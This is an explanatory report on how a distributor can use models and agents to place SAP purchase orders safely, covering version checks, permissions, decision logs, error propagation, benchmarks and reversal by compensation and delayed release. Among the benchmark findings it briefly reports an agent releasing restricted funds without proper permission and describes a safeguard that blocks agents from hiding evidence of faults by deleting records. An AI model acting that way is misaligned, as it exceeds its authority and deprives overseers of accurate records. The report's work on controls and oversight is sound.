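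Protection against overwriting other people's changes may be off by default. Sim, which makes software for building agents, offers tools for reading and updating SAP records. If the agent's designer doesn't supply an ETag, which identifies a version of a record, the tools overwrite the record even if it has changed since the agent read it. That default is convenient in a demonstration but a poor choice for an order that buyers and other software also edit.

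Conflicting changes can also cause extra work for approvers. SAP's *FAQ for Manage Purchase Orders App* notes that changes to certain fields restart an order's approval, so two processes that keep correcting each other could send an approver the same order repeatedly.

Locks and version checks apply to individual records, so they can miss conflicts between processes that write to different records. For example, two processes might read the same shortage of 100 valves at a warehouse. One orders 100 valves, and the other transfers 100 from a second warehouse. Both documents are written without an error, and the warehouse gets twice what it needs.

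Mraz and colleagues call everything a task reads and writes its "footprint", and propose software that compares footprints to find such conflicts. They illustrated the problem with teams of coding agents that used two Anthropic models. In one task, the agents had to change a component that many other files relied on. They made no errors when they worked one at a time. When they worked in parallel, with only the planned order of tasks enforced, they took about 40% less time but overwrote each other's work or missed changes that affected them. The researchers then fed the failed plan back to the model to find the missing dependencies. The new plan succeeded and was 1.23 times as fast as working in sequence.

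These were programming tasks, each run five times, so the figures don't predict how purchasing agents would perform. But the distributor could use the same idea by processing different products in parallel and handling all orders and transfers for any one product in sequence.

### Accounts, permissions and the decision log

The distributor's forecasting model needs permission to read stock and sales data, but not to create orders. The program that writes approved orders needs permission to create one document type for the relevant warehouses, and it doesn't need to be able to change suppliers' bank details. If the model and the program use separate accounts, a fault in the model can produce bad recommendations but can't bypass the rule layer.

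The account that creates orders should also be unable to approve them, edit the rules or add suppliers to the approved list, much as auditors expect companies to divide these duties among staff. SAP's workflow accepts individual users or whole roles as approvers, so the distributor has to make sure the software's account doesn't gain approval rights through a role. If the distributor uses an agent, it is safer to let the agent only propose an order and have an ordinary program with its own account apply the rules and create the order.

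Approval duties may need to change too. Braintree advises finance teams to decide whether the person who approves manually entered invoices should also approve those an agent prepares, or whether the agent's work needs someone more senior. It also recommends a second approval when the value or supplier risk exceeds a set level, whatever the agent recommends.

Companies will probably have more such accounts to manage. SAP's chief technology officer told Tredger that the company's agent gateway is fully interoperable with other suppliers' agents. If several agents share one account, the account name doesn't show which of them placed an order, and locking the account to stop one agent stops them all.

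Even with separate accounts, the ERP system's records don't explain a decision. SAP notes that its change log lists orders made through the purchase-order BAPI under the technical code SE38 rather than the code for the purchasing screen. That may help an investigator spot machine-made orders, but it doesn't show which model proposed the order or which rule allowed it.

The distributor therefore needs a decision log of its own. For the valves, each entry should contain:

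- the decision's ID, the idempotency key and the resulting purchase-order number
- the versions of the model, the score-conversion curve and the rules, with the row that matched
- the raw score, the converted score and the threshold
- the stock, sales, price and supplier status that the software used, and the results of the recheck
- the account, the request, SAP's reply and the time of each step

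The log should store the input values themselves, because the stock record may have changed by the time someone follows a link to it. The software should also write the first part of the log entry before it calls SAP. If it waits until afterwards, a crash can leave an order with no explanation. At five kilobytes per decision, 2,000 decisions a day take up only ten megabytes a day.

Technical IDs help connect the log with SAP's records. SAP's integration software attaches a message ID to each call, which staff can use to trace duplicates. Some connections drop this ID unless an administrator allows it through. Each night, the distributor can compare the log with the orders that the software's account created. An order with no log entry, two orders for one decision, and an approved decision with no order all need investigating.

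### What business systems lack when agents call

Mraz and colleagues argue that most business systems were built for people, who make requests infrequently, deliberately and mostly correctly. Agents may try several approaches at once, send many requests in parallel and abandon much of what they start. They propose five features that would make outside systems safer for agents to use. An SAP customer like the distributor has only partial substitutes for these features.

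| Proposed feature | Closest thing the distributor has |
|---|---|
| One ID follows a task through every system, and each system can undo all the effects linked to it | An idempotency key stops one call from running twice but undoes nothing |
| A write stays tentative until the caller confirms it, or comes with a way to compensate for it | BAPIs wait for a commit, but the cloud web APIs create active orders |
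| A write succeeds only if the data the task read is still current | A version check covers the order itself, but not the stock and sales figures behind it |
| Every operation declares whether it only reads, is safe to repeat or is reversible, and names the operation that reverses it | The Model Context Protocol has labels for some of these properties |
| Each agent can work on a cheap private copy of the data, and the system shows any conflicts when it merges the copies | A test system allows trial orders but doesn't merge them into the live records |

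The paper also recommends that systems confirm when a change is permanent and visible, not just when they have accepted a request. Such confirmation would have helped the forum user whose order number didn't match any order.

These features may still be needed as models improve. In the coding experiments, the stronger model wrote plans that led to fewer conflicts, but Mraz and colleagues expect companies to respond to better models by giving them longer tasks, more parallel work and more consequential permissions, which would increase the need for coordination. They consider coordination harder in supply chains than in programming, because programmers can work on a private copy and discard it, while a supplier may act on an order as soon as it arrives.

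Tentative writes would help, but they can tie up suppliers' stock. If the distributor's agent provisionally orders 100 valves from each of five suppliers while it compares terms, the suppliers may set aside 500 valves in total when the distributor needs only 100. The reservations would have to expire, and the paper does not settle how to set a time limit that releases the stock promptly without cancelling legitimate work that takes an agent hours.

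## How a wrong entry spreads

The distributor can send every order exactly once, through an account with the right permissions, and still order the wrong quantity. Other people and programs then act on that order, and some of them pass the mistake on.

### From the order to the payment

Suppose the model recommends 100 filters for a warehouse that sells about 100 a week. They cost €15 each, so the rule layer approves an order for €1,500. The software then enters the order as 100 cases of 12, or 1,200 filters for €18,000. The distributor hasn't yet built the read-back check or the €5,000 approval limit in its ERP system, so the order goes out.

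| Step | What happens | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier accepts the order | The supplier sets aside or makes 1,200 filters | A sales clerk who knows that the distributor usually buys 100 |
| The cash forecast updates | It includes €16,500 too much in payments | Probably nobody, since the distributor buys €3 million of goods a day |
| The goods arrive | The warehouse receives 100 cases | Dock staff who usually see eight or nine cases, although the delivery matches the order |
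| The invoice arrives | The supplier bills €18,000 | A clerk who remembers the usual amount, although the invoice matches the order too |
| The payment goes out | €18,000 leaves the bank | Probably nobody |
| The filters sit in the warehouse | The model stops recommending them for about 11 weeks | A planner who reviews slow-moving stock |

The accounts department's main protection is the three-way match, which compares the invoice with the order and the record of goods received. It catches a supplier that bills for goods it never delivered. But it doesn't check whether the order is correct, and here all three documents agree on 100 cases at €180 each. If the software had also entered the wrong price, €15 a case, the order would have totalled €1,500 and the €18,000 invoice would have failed the match. A duplicate order from a retry also passes, because it has its own delivery and invoice.

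The supplier's clerk and the dock staff are the most likely to catch the error early because they know things that aren't in the order, such as how many filters the distributor usually buys. But if the supplier uses software like Oracle's to turn customers' purchase orders into sales orders, the clerk may never see the order.

The dock staff can compound the error by booking the 100 cases into stock as 100 single filters. After a week's sales, the record will then show an empty shelf when 1,100 filters are still on it. The model will recommend another 100, and unless someone has fixed the unit, another 1,200 will arrive.

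### Side effects inside the system

Some effects follow within seconds because business systems contain rules by which one change triggers others. At the distributor, the order for 1,200 filters might cancel a planned transfer from another warehouse because projected stock is now high. If a buyer later cancels the order, the system may not restore the transfer.

*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents can cope with such side effects. The tests used a trial version of ServiceNow, a system companies use to manage things like IT equipment and support requests. This version had more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, which are longer automatic procedures.

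In one example, an agent has to assign two pieces of equipment to an employee whose security clearance is high enough for both. But one workflow lowers the clearance of anyone who holds more than three items. The first assignment takes the employee past that limit, and the lower clearance triggers a second workflow that removes equipment the employee may no longer hold. The agent receives only confirmation that its requests succeeded.

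The researchers gave four models 50 tasks that took 13 steps on average. They then repeated the test while showing the agents a log of every database field that changed.

| Model | Completed the task | Completed it without breaking a rule | Completed it without breaking a rule, with the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 30% |
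| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 14% |

GPT-5.1's 2% is a single task. It did what was asked in 11 tasks but broke a rule in ten of them, so a company that checked only whether the agent had done what it asked would have counted 11 successes. The log helped every model, but it doubled Sonnet's cost per task, from $1.79 to $3.60, and Sonnet still broke a rule in about half of the tasks it completed with the log. These models are about a year old, and the researchers chose tasks in which hidden effects matter, so the figures don't show how often a current agent would break a rule in routine work.

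An agent could also read the rules before it acts. In *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict which fields an action would change, then scored the overlap between the predicted and real changes. For example, if an action changes ten fields and a model predicts eight changes, five of them correctly, there are 13 different changes in all and the score is 5/13, or 38%. Four leading models scored between 38% and 42% with the relevant rules and about 10% without them.

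Training on past records did little to make up for not having the rules. The researchers trained three smaller models on recorded changes from other simulated companies, but without the rules the best score rose only from about 10% to 12%. The same action can have different effects at two companies that use the same software, and administrators keep changing the rules. An agent that worked well at another distributor may therefore cause new side effects at this one.

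### Orders that grow along the supply chain

A wrong order also enters other companies' forecasts. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) describes how orders tend to vary more the further a company is from the final customer. Shops sold Procter & Gamble's Pampers nappies at a fairly steady rate, but distributors' orders varied more, and Procter & Gamble's orders for materials varied more still.

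One cause is that each company treats its customers' orders as a measure of demand. Suppose the distributor is the filter's only buyer and normally orders 100 a week. The manufacturer's software forecasts demand as the average of the last four weekly orders and aims to keep twice that amount in stock. The order for 1,200 raises the forecast from 100 to 375 and the stock target from 200 to 750. The software therefore schedules production of 1,750 filters, 1,200 to fill the order and 550 to build up the stock.

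If the company that makes the filter housings uses the same rule, its forecast rises to about 513, and it schedules 2,575 housings. The distributor's customers still buy 100 filters a week. The distributor won't need more for almost three months, and until then the manufacturer has no buyer for the 750 filters it has in stock.

Lee and colleagues also blame price promotions, large batched orders, and shortages. When goods are scarce, customers order more than they need because they expect only partial deliveries. A wrong order can create such a shortage. If the supplier takes the 1,200 filters from stock that other customers were relying on, those customers may receive partial deliveries and increase their next orders, which the supplier's software would again treat as growing demand.

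One of the paper's remedies is for companies to share sales data with their suppliers. The manufacturer could then compare the order for 1,200 filters with steady sales of 100 a week and query the order before making the filters. Sharing only the distributor's forecasts or purchase orders would be less useful, because both can contain the original mistake.

### Two pricing programs and a book about flies

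Two programs can also produce absurd results by reacting to each other, even when none of the data is wrong. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a textbook whose price reached $23 million because algorithms tracked competitors' prices. The book was *The Making of a Fly*, by the biologist Peter Lawrence. Another biologist, Michael Eisen, explained how it happened in an April 2011 blog post.

Two sellers on Amazon were offering new copies. About once a day, the first seller set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's, to be slightly cheaper. The second seller then set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Eisen guessed that the second seller didn't have a copy and needed the margin to buy one if a customer ordered.

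Each round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. At that rate, a book priced at $100 would pass $23 million in 52 days. The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93. Then one of the sellers apparently noticed, and the price fell to about $106.

Either rule would have passed a test against a competitor with a fixed price. Together they drove prices up because the product of their multipliers was greater than 1. If the second seller had charged 0.1% more than the first instead of 27% more, the product would have been about 0.9993, and both prices would have fallen slowly. Neither seller could have calculated the product in advance without knowing the other's rule, but a maximum price in either program would have stopped the climb.

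The $23 million price did little damage because nobody was going to pay it. A price that is far too low does more damage because customers buy at that price. In another case that Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite, thousands of products went on sale at £0.01, and small sellers lost up to £100,000.

The distributor could create a loop like this between two of its own programs. Suppose its pricing software finds 12 weeks' stock of filters and cuts the price, and sales rise from 100 to 140 a week. The forecasting model has no data on discounts, so once the surplus is gone, it recommends ordering 140 a week. The discount ends, sales fall back to 100, stock builds up, and the pricing software cuts the price again.

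The team that runs the forecasting model may not know that the pricing software reacts to the model's orders. Sculley and colleagues use the term "undeclared consumer" for a system that uses a model's output without its operators' knowledge. The distributor can find some of these systems by giving each program its own account for reading data and keeping a list of what each one reads. Before changing the forecasting model, it can run the model and the pricing software together on several months of simulated sales, which would expose a loop that separate tests miss.

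### How a model can learn from its own mistakes

A company's records also become training data. In *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006) analysed what can happen when a model's decisions affect the data it learns from. Airlines hold back some seats for passengers who will pay a high fare. If an airline holds back too few, some of those passengers buy the cheaper tickets still on sale. The records then show fewer high-fare sales, so the software forecasts fewer high-fare passengers and holds back even fewer seats for the next flight.

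The distributor can have the same problem with a sealant that keeps for only a week. Weekly demand is equally likely to be any amount between 80 and 120 tubes, so it averages 100. The distributor throws away whatever it doesn't sell that week. The model starts by ordering 100 tubes a week. After enough weeks for chance to even out, it sets the new order equal to average recorded sales.

The flaw is that the distributor can't sell more than it has. If customers want 115 tubes in a week when it has 100, the records show sales of 100. The average therefore falls after weeks of low demand and can't recover when demand is high.

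For an order of *Q* tubes, the chance that demand is below *Q* is (*Q* − 80)/40. When that happens, the average leftover is half of *Q* − 80. Multiplying the two gives an average leftover of (*Q* − 80)²/80, so average sales are

*Q* − (*Q* − 80)²/80

With 100 tubes, an average of 5 (400/80) are left over and 95 are sold. The model therefore orders 95 in the next round, and the process repeats.

| Round | Weekly order | Average recorded sales | Share of weeks in which demand exceeds stock | Average unmet demand |
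|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 95.0 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 2 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 63% | 7.8 |
| 3 | 92.2 | 90.3 | 70% | 9.7 |
| 4 | 90.3 | 89.0 | 74% | 11.0 |

After ten updates, the order is about 85 and still falling towards 80, although customers want as much sealant as ever. In the first round, the model forecast sales of 100 tubes and recorded sales were 95, a gap of 5. The gap then shrinks to 2.8, 1.9 and 1.3, so a manager who compares forecasts with recorded sales will conclude that the model is getting more accurate, and might even lower the threshold for acting without review.

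Leaving out the weeks that sold out makes the estimate worse. With an order of 100, demand in the remaining weeks was between 80 and 100, averaging 90. The model should instead treat a sold-out week as evidence that demand was *at least* 100, which standard statistical methods can do. The distributor could also order 120 tubes in a few randomly chosen weeks to measure demand above 100.

Most companies hold some extra stock, which limits the spiral. If the distributor added five tubes to average sales each time, the order would stay at 100. With a smaller margin, the order would fall more slowly and stop at a level the margin could sustain. For a margin of one tube, that level would be about 89.

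### Stock records that hide the problem

To correct for sold-out weeks, the distributor has to know when it sold out, but stock records are often wrong. In *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, DeHoratius and Raman (2008) examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one large retailer and found that 65% were inaccurate. That figure includes small discrepancies, and a distributor's warehouse may have more accurate records than a shop, where customers move and steal things.

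The most harmful error for a reordering model is a record that shows stock when there is none. Suppose a pallet of 40 valves goes missing and the record still shows 40. The software doesn't order more because the recorded stock is sufficient. Nobody can buy a valve, so the record stays at 40, and the model treats several weeks without sales as a lack of demand. It also doesn't correct for the empty shelf, because the record shows that the valves never sold out.

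*Information Inaccuracy in Inventory Systems* (Kang and Gershwin, 2005) showed that the sales a company loses in this way can far exceed the value of the missing stock. The distributor could ask someone to count the stock whenever a product that normally sells every week goes two weeks without a sale. Sometimes the shelf would be full and demand would really have fallen, but a count takes only a few minutes.

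Wrong decisions can also get into the training data more directly. For example, if SAP Cash Application posts a payment against the wrong invoice and nobody corrects the match, the next version may learn to make the same mistake. The distributor could use its decision log to find the entries the software made alone and leave them out of training unless later evidence confirmed them, such as a customer agreeing that a particular invoice was settled.

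### Agents that build on their own work

An agent that keeps a company's books starts each month from its own balances from the month before, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) describes AccountingBench, in which Penrose Labs gave models a year's financial data from a real software company. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of human accountants' figures. By the end, overall balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

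The models sometimes recorded transactions before they had understood the source data, then had trouble correcting them. Models have improved greatly since that test, so the 15% figure is mainly of historical interest, but newer ones still carry errors forward. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested models on long data analyses and found that problems specific to long tasks caused from 52% of failures (GPT-5.4) to 69% (Kimi K2.6). In the largest group of these, a step was correct in itself but used a wrong result from an earlier step. Checking each step separately would not reveal such an error, just as the three-way match doesn't reveal a wrong order.

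The test closest to the distributor's work is ERP-Bench, from Rana and Ivanov's *Anchor* (2026). It was built in a working copy of the ERP product Odoo and has 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks. One might require an agent to meet several customers' deadlines at the lowest cost while following rules on suppliers and stock. The agents followed all the rules in 25.9% of trials and found the best solution in 17.4%. On harder tasks, they tended to break explicit rules, not just pay slightly too much.

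These averages cover five models and three ways of operating the software, so the best combination did better. The tasks are also much harder than reordering one product. Still, an agent's order could look sensible on its own but break a rule about the whole plan, for example by using stock that another customer needed. The distributor's rule layer wouldn't catch that because it checks one order at a time.

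*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently agents do bookkeeping. Nine models each tried 160 tasks eight times, working for ten invented companies that were closing their books for the month. To solve a task, a model had to meet all of its criteria, about 14 on average. Claude Fable 5 met the most criteria, 56.4%. But GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of solving a task on all eight tries, at only 2.6%, and 93 of the tasks were never solved by any model.

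The models usually found the right documents, and often calculated the right figures, before going wrong. Fable treated a programme director's report as written permission from a donor and released $15,000 of restricted funds. In seven of the 74 failures the researchers classified, a model reached a correct result and then dropped or contradicted it. Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026) point out in *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* that a dropped result can still lead to a bad journal entry, and that the entry doesn't show that the model once had the right answer.

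The low scores don't mean that people would do better. The researchers chose these tasks because earlier models had scored badly on them. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that 12 junior accountants averaged about 37% on simplified versions of four tasks, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts, each in less than ten minutes. The accountants had no colleagues to ask and didn't know the companies, and a single overlooked number could ruin a score. They would have had help in an ordinary office, though an agent might have help there too.

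Scores have risen since July. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports 71.5% for Gemini 4 Argon, 70.7% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 70.4% for Claude Fable 5.2 on a newer version of the test with 100 tasks. These scores are too close to rank. Part of the rise may come from the change in tasks rather than from better models. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports that the best models still fully complete only a small share of the tasks on the first try, and a company that lets an agent write to its ledger without review relies on that first try.

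Consistency can be much higher on other work. In a related test of tasks from banking, law and consulting, Mercor (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra solved 56.3% of tasks on all four tries. Some of the remaining variation came from models looking up information in one run but not in another. The distributor can remove that source of error for its filters by having ordinary software fetch the pack size for every order, so the agent never has to decide whether to check it.

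## Reversing a wrong entry

Suppose someone at the distributor notices that the software has ordered 100 cases of filters, 1,200 in all, instead of 100 single filters. Depending on how far the order has got, the same cancel button might delete an entry that nobody outside the company has seen, add a second entry that offsets the first, or send a cancellation request that the supplier may refuse.

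### Rollback, reversal and compensation

The database logs the old values as a program makes each change, so that it can restore them if the program rolls back before committing. In *The Transaction Concept* (1981), the computer scientist Jim Gray explained why the database also has to hide the changes from other programs until the commit. Otherwise a second program could read an unfinished order, book a lorry for it and commit the booking, which would stay in place even if the order was rolled back.

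After the commit, the records can be corrected only by a reversal, a new entry that cancels the wrong one. Gray traced this practice to the days when accountants kept their books on clay tablets or paper. If the distributor posts an €18,000 invoice by mistake, a reversal takes €18,000 off both the stock account and the debt to the supplier.

A reversal corrects only the company's own records. Gray used the term "real" for actions that nobody can undo, such as a cash machine paying out money. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, he gave the example of handing someone a dollar bill. The giver can only ask for it back, which is a new action, and the other person may refuse. Similarly, a distributor cannot undo an order that has reached a supplier and can only compensate for its effects.

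In The Register's *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray* (2006), Gray said that he and others had worked on more elaborate transactions for 25 years without much success, and that designers of workflow software had largely accepted the accountants' view.

Reversing a record without also dealing with its real-world effects can make things worse. If someone reverses the warehouse receipt for the 1,200 filters while they are still on the shelf, the record will show no stock and the model will order more.

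### Compensating one step at a time

Many business processes have several steps, each of which commits separately. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed giving each step a compensating step in advance. They called such a process a saga. For a saga with steps T1 to Tn, the software guarantees one of two outcomes. Either every step succeeds, or the software compensates for the completed steps in reverse order:

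T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

The distributor's order could work like this:

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve warehouse space | Release the space |
| 2 | Book transport | Cancel the booking |
| 3 | Place the order with the supplier | None needed |

If the supplier rejects the order, the software cancels the transport and then releases the space. It undoes the steps in reverse because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If the software released the space first and then crashed, a lorry could still be on its way with nowhere to unload.

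The last step needs no compensation within the saga, because the process is complete once it succeeds, so it makes sense to put the hardest action to undo there. In the earlier crash example, the distributor created the order first and then tried to book a lorry, so a shortage of lorries left it with an order to cancel.

Compensation doesn't always restore the old values. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's example, a customer cancels an airline seat. The software can't put back the number of reservations from before the booking, because other customers may have booked since, so it has to subtract one from the current number. Or suppose the distributor's software wrongly adds 100 valves to a stock record of 500, and the warehouse then sells 80. The record now shows 520. Restoring the old figure of 500 would erase the sales from the record, while subtracting 100 gives the correct figure of 420.

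A compensating step can fail too. If the program that cancels transport has a bug, running it again will probably produce the same error, so the saga can neither finish nor back out. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggested that programmers supply an alternative routine that does the same job differently, or that a person fix the faulty one and let the saga continue. They admitted that the second option was inelegant but considered it practical, partly because a waiting saga doesn't lock records that other programs need. Gray's last resort was a message asking a person for help.

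The carrier's deadline for free cancellation may pass while a programmer repairs the cancellation. For temporary faults, going forward can be better than undoing the earlier steps. If the warehouse calendar is down for ten minutes, the software can keep trying to reserve the space instead of abandoning the order. Garcia-Molina and Salem noted that a saga that always goes forward needs no compensating steps, provided every step eventually succeeds.

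Sagas were designed for processes that fail partway. The filter order completed every step without an error, so nothing would trigger its compensation. Someone has to notice the mistake first, and the longer that takes, the fewer options there are for reversing the order.

### Taking back the filters

The distributor needs 100 filters, so it should keep nine cases (108 filters) and get rid of the other 91, which cost €16,380.

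| When someone notices | Change to the distributor's records | What it needs from the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order goes out | Roll back or cancel the order and enter the right quantity | Nothing |
| After the supplier confirms | Reduce the order to nine cases | Agreement to cancel 91 cases, perhaps for a fee |
| After delivery | Record the return of 91 cases and a credit against the invoice | Agreement to take them back, probably with a restocking charge |
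| After payment | The same, plus €16,380 that the supplier now owes | A refund or a credit against later orders |

From the second row onwards, the supplier can refuse to reverse the order, because it accepted a valid order and may have turned away other customers to fill it. After payment, the distributor also needs the supplier to still have the money to get a refund.

A full reversal may cost more than keeping the stock. If the supplier charges 15% for restocking, returning 91 cases costs about €2,460 plus transport. The distributor sells 100 filters a week, so it could instead keep all 1,200 and sell the surplus over the following 11 weeks. If storage and tied-up cash cost 0.5% of the stock's value a week, keeping the extra 1,100 filters costs about €450 (an average of €8,250 of surplus stock for 11 weeks). Compensation would then mean correcting the unit in the software and making sure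 the pricing program doesn't discount the surplus. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* describes a range of compensations, from traditional undo to special-purpose actions written for one application.

That option depends on the product. The sealant that keeps for only a week would go to waste, and a made-to-measure part may have no other buyer. For such goods, catching the error does little good except in the cases in the first two rows of the table.

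### One penny, $900 million and $81 trillion

The penny prices that Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention came from a 2014 repricing fault on Amazon. Correcting a price takes one entry, but it affects only later sales. The seller has to cancel each existing order separately and, once a parcel has shipped, ask the customer to return it. The highest reported loss was £100,000, which a seller whose goods were worth £20 each would reach after about 5,000 sales.

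In a single payment run on 11 August 2020, Citigroup's subsidiary Citibank meant to send $7.8 million of interest to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company, but sent over $900 million of its own money, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *No 500M windfall for lenders in mistaken wire transfer case* (2022). The Second Circuit explained in its appeal ruling, *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), that the easiest way to make the interest payment was to enter the whole loan as repaid. Staff were supposed to direct the principal, about $894 million, to an internal account so that it never left the bank.

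Cadwalader's *When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough* describes how Citibank's software sent every payment outside the bank unless staff overrode that default. The title refers to the bank's rule that three people must approve such a transaction.

Citibank discovered the error the next day and asked for the principal back. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but others, who had received more than $500 million, refused, according to the law firm Choate (2022). They had a strong reason to keep the money because Revlon was in such difficulty that its debt was trading at 20% to 30% of face value. Full repayment was therefore worth at least three times the market price.

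In February 2021 a district court let those lenders keep the money, under a New York rule that can protect a creditor who receives a mistaken payment of a debt. The Second Circuit threw out that judgment on 8 September 2022, because the lenders had notice of the mistake and the loan was not yet due. In December 2022, 28 months after the payment, Citibank settled with all ten lenders, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020). The distributor would have a weaker case over its filters, since it ordered the 100 cases, received them and owed the money.

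In April 2024 Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025) traces the error to four payments that a sanctions check had stopped in mid-March. The bank cleared them, but they remained stuck, so an employee had to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The employee failed to delete the 15 zeros already in the amount field.

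A second employee checked the transaction and missed the error. A third noticed a problem with the bank's balances 90 minutes after the payment posted, and the bank reversed the payment several hours later. The sum was about 90,000 times the Revlon payment, but a correcting entry was enough because the money had moved only between two of Citigroup's own ledger accounts. The bank says its controls would also have stopped any funds from leaving. An internal report counted ten near misses of at least $1 billion that year and 13 the year before, where a near miss is a wrong amount that the bank was able to recover.

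The difference in outcomes between Citigroup's two errors is a good argument for keeping automated payments in an internal account until separate checks have finished. But people made both errors and other people approved them, without a learned model, so the cases don't show how often models go wrong.

### Recovery software for agents

Agents complicate compensation because they choose their steps as they go, so a programmer can't write out the whole saga in advance. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) presents software that logs every tool call and builds the reverse sequence from that log. When a call fails, RAC first retries it if the fault looks temporary, then uses a language model to find an alternative tool. If neither works, it compensates for each completed step, starting with the most recent.

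To reverse a flight booking, RAC must match "book flight" with "cancel flight" and pass on the right booking number. Developers can specify these pairs in the agent's settings, or the maker of a tool can add them to its description in the Model Context Protocol. This would supply part of what Mraz and colleagues want from business systems, namely a label on each write that names the operation that reverses it. If RAC finds no pair, it uses a language model to identify one.

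The researchers tested RAC on simulated customer service and on planning tasks such as scheduling and logistics, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model. In the customer service tests, an agent could succeed by finishing the task or by handing it over without leaving stray changes.

| Customer service tests | Ordinary agent | Agent with RAC |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 82% | 97% |
| Retail | 90% | 100% |
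| Telecoms | 45% | 99% |

In a harder test, closer to the distributor's problem, the agent had to book flights for three people. The researchers made the third booking fail, so the agent had to cancel the first two. It succeeded in two of three attempts with RAC and in none without it. But with the stronger GPT-5.4, the agent failed all three attempts even with RAC. These are too few attempts to establish a success rate, but they give no reason to assume that a better model will make recovery reliable.

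Unnecessary compensation is another danger. Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM, which plans a whole task in advance and replans when something goes wrong. In one run without the usual limits, SagaLLM carried out 34,000 unnecessary compensations, each of which could be a cancellation sent to a supplier in a real company. The researchers had to repair SagaLLM's code to get it to run, so this may not be its normal behaviour.

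RAC's riskiest assumption is that a tool has no side effects if the software can't find a way to reverse it. This avoids needless errors over harmless actions such as printing to a screen. But an email to a supplier has no reversing tool either, so RAC would treat it as harmless. A company should mark tools with irreversible side effects and require approval before an agent uses them. RAC also starts recovery only when it detects an error. Developers can add prompts that look for errors in meaning, but without a prompt that compares units, RAC would count the order for 100 cases as a success.

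*Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) describes a system meant to stop bad entries before they are committed. It treats everything a language model produces as a proposal, which ordinary code checks against a set of rules and the current records. Only accepted proposals enter a permanent log, and messages to the outside world wait in an outbox until after the commit.

The same checks apply to repairs. For example, Mnemosyne rejects a compensation that would remove something other live entries depend on, such as a refund that cancels a reservation while shipped goods still need it. It also rejects a repair that hides evidence of the original fault, such as an agent deleting a failed count to resolve a stock discrepancy.

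In nine sets of safety tests, Mnemosyne rejected every violation the tests targeted and still accepted valid work. It also received 80 proposals from four language models, none of which led to an invalid entry. It accepted 24 of the 40 proposals made partway through a task. The checks reduced throughput by 5.2% to 6.6%, which would hardly matter at 2,000 orders a day.

Chang and Geng state that the protection extends only to hazards the rules cover. Without a rule about pack sizes, an order for 100 cases would pass. They also assume that every write goes through the checks. At the distributor, buyers enter orders directly in SAP and the pricing program has its own account, so Mnemosyne's log could be incomplete. If the log contains a wrong stock count, Mnemosyne cannot independently check what is on the shelf.

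*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a wider control system. One part decides whether an agent's action is acceptable, given who delegated the work and what the agent has already done. Four others carry out the decision through the company's existing controls on networks, identities, devices and data. The system can allow, refuse, pause, change or postpone an action, pass it to a person, reduce the agent's permissions, or roll the action back.

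Tallam measured only the core that applies the policies, which reached each decision in under ten microseconds, and left a test with live agents for later. These measurements don't show whether rollback works in practice. The design relies on the company's existing systems to carry out the core's decisions. If SAP has no operation to reverse a particular entry, or the supplier has already shipped the goods, a decision to roll back has no effect.

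For the distributor, Mnemosyne's outbox is the most useful idea in the three proposals, and it can build one without any of this software.

### Drafts and delayed release

An entry is easiest to reverse before it takes effect. If the transaction system supports drafts, the software can write a draft that a later step makes live. With SAP's cloud web APIs, the distributor would instead need its own outbox.

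The outbox follows Gray's method for real actions, in which the program first logs the action and carries it out only after the commit. Each action has a unique number that serves as an idempotency key. The distributor can add a waiting period, during which a person or a program can withdraw the order without involving the supplier.

Waiting helps only if something in the meantime could reveal the error. The distributor could use the time to compare each quantity with past orders, look for products that appear twice, and have a buyer check the largest orders. A two-hour hold would have given enough time to the employee who caught the $81 trillion credit after 90 minutes. Citibank noticed the Revlon payment the next day, so it would have needed an overnight hold, and it might not have noticed at all if the money had still been in the bank.

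The delay has a price. Suppose the distributor holds its 1,600 unreviewed orders for a full day, and one product in 50 runs out as a result, losing €50 of margin. That comes to €1 per order, or €1,600 a day. The 16 wrong orders among them cost €400 each, so the checks have to catch at least four of the 16 for the hold to pay for itself. More generally, a hold is worthwhile if

error rate × share of errors caught × loss avoided > cost of waiting

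With the distributor's figures, the break-even point is 0.01 × 0.25 × €400, or €1.

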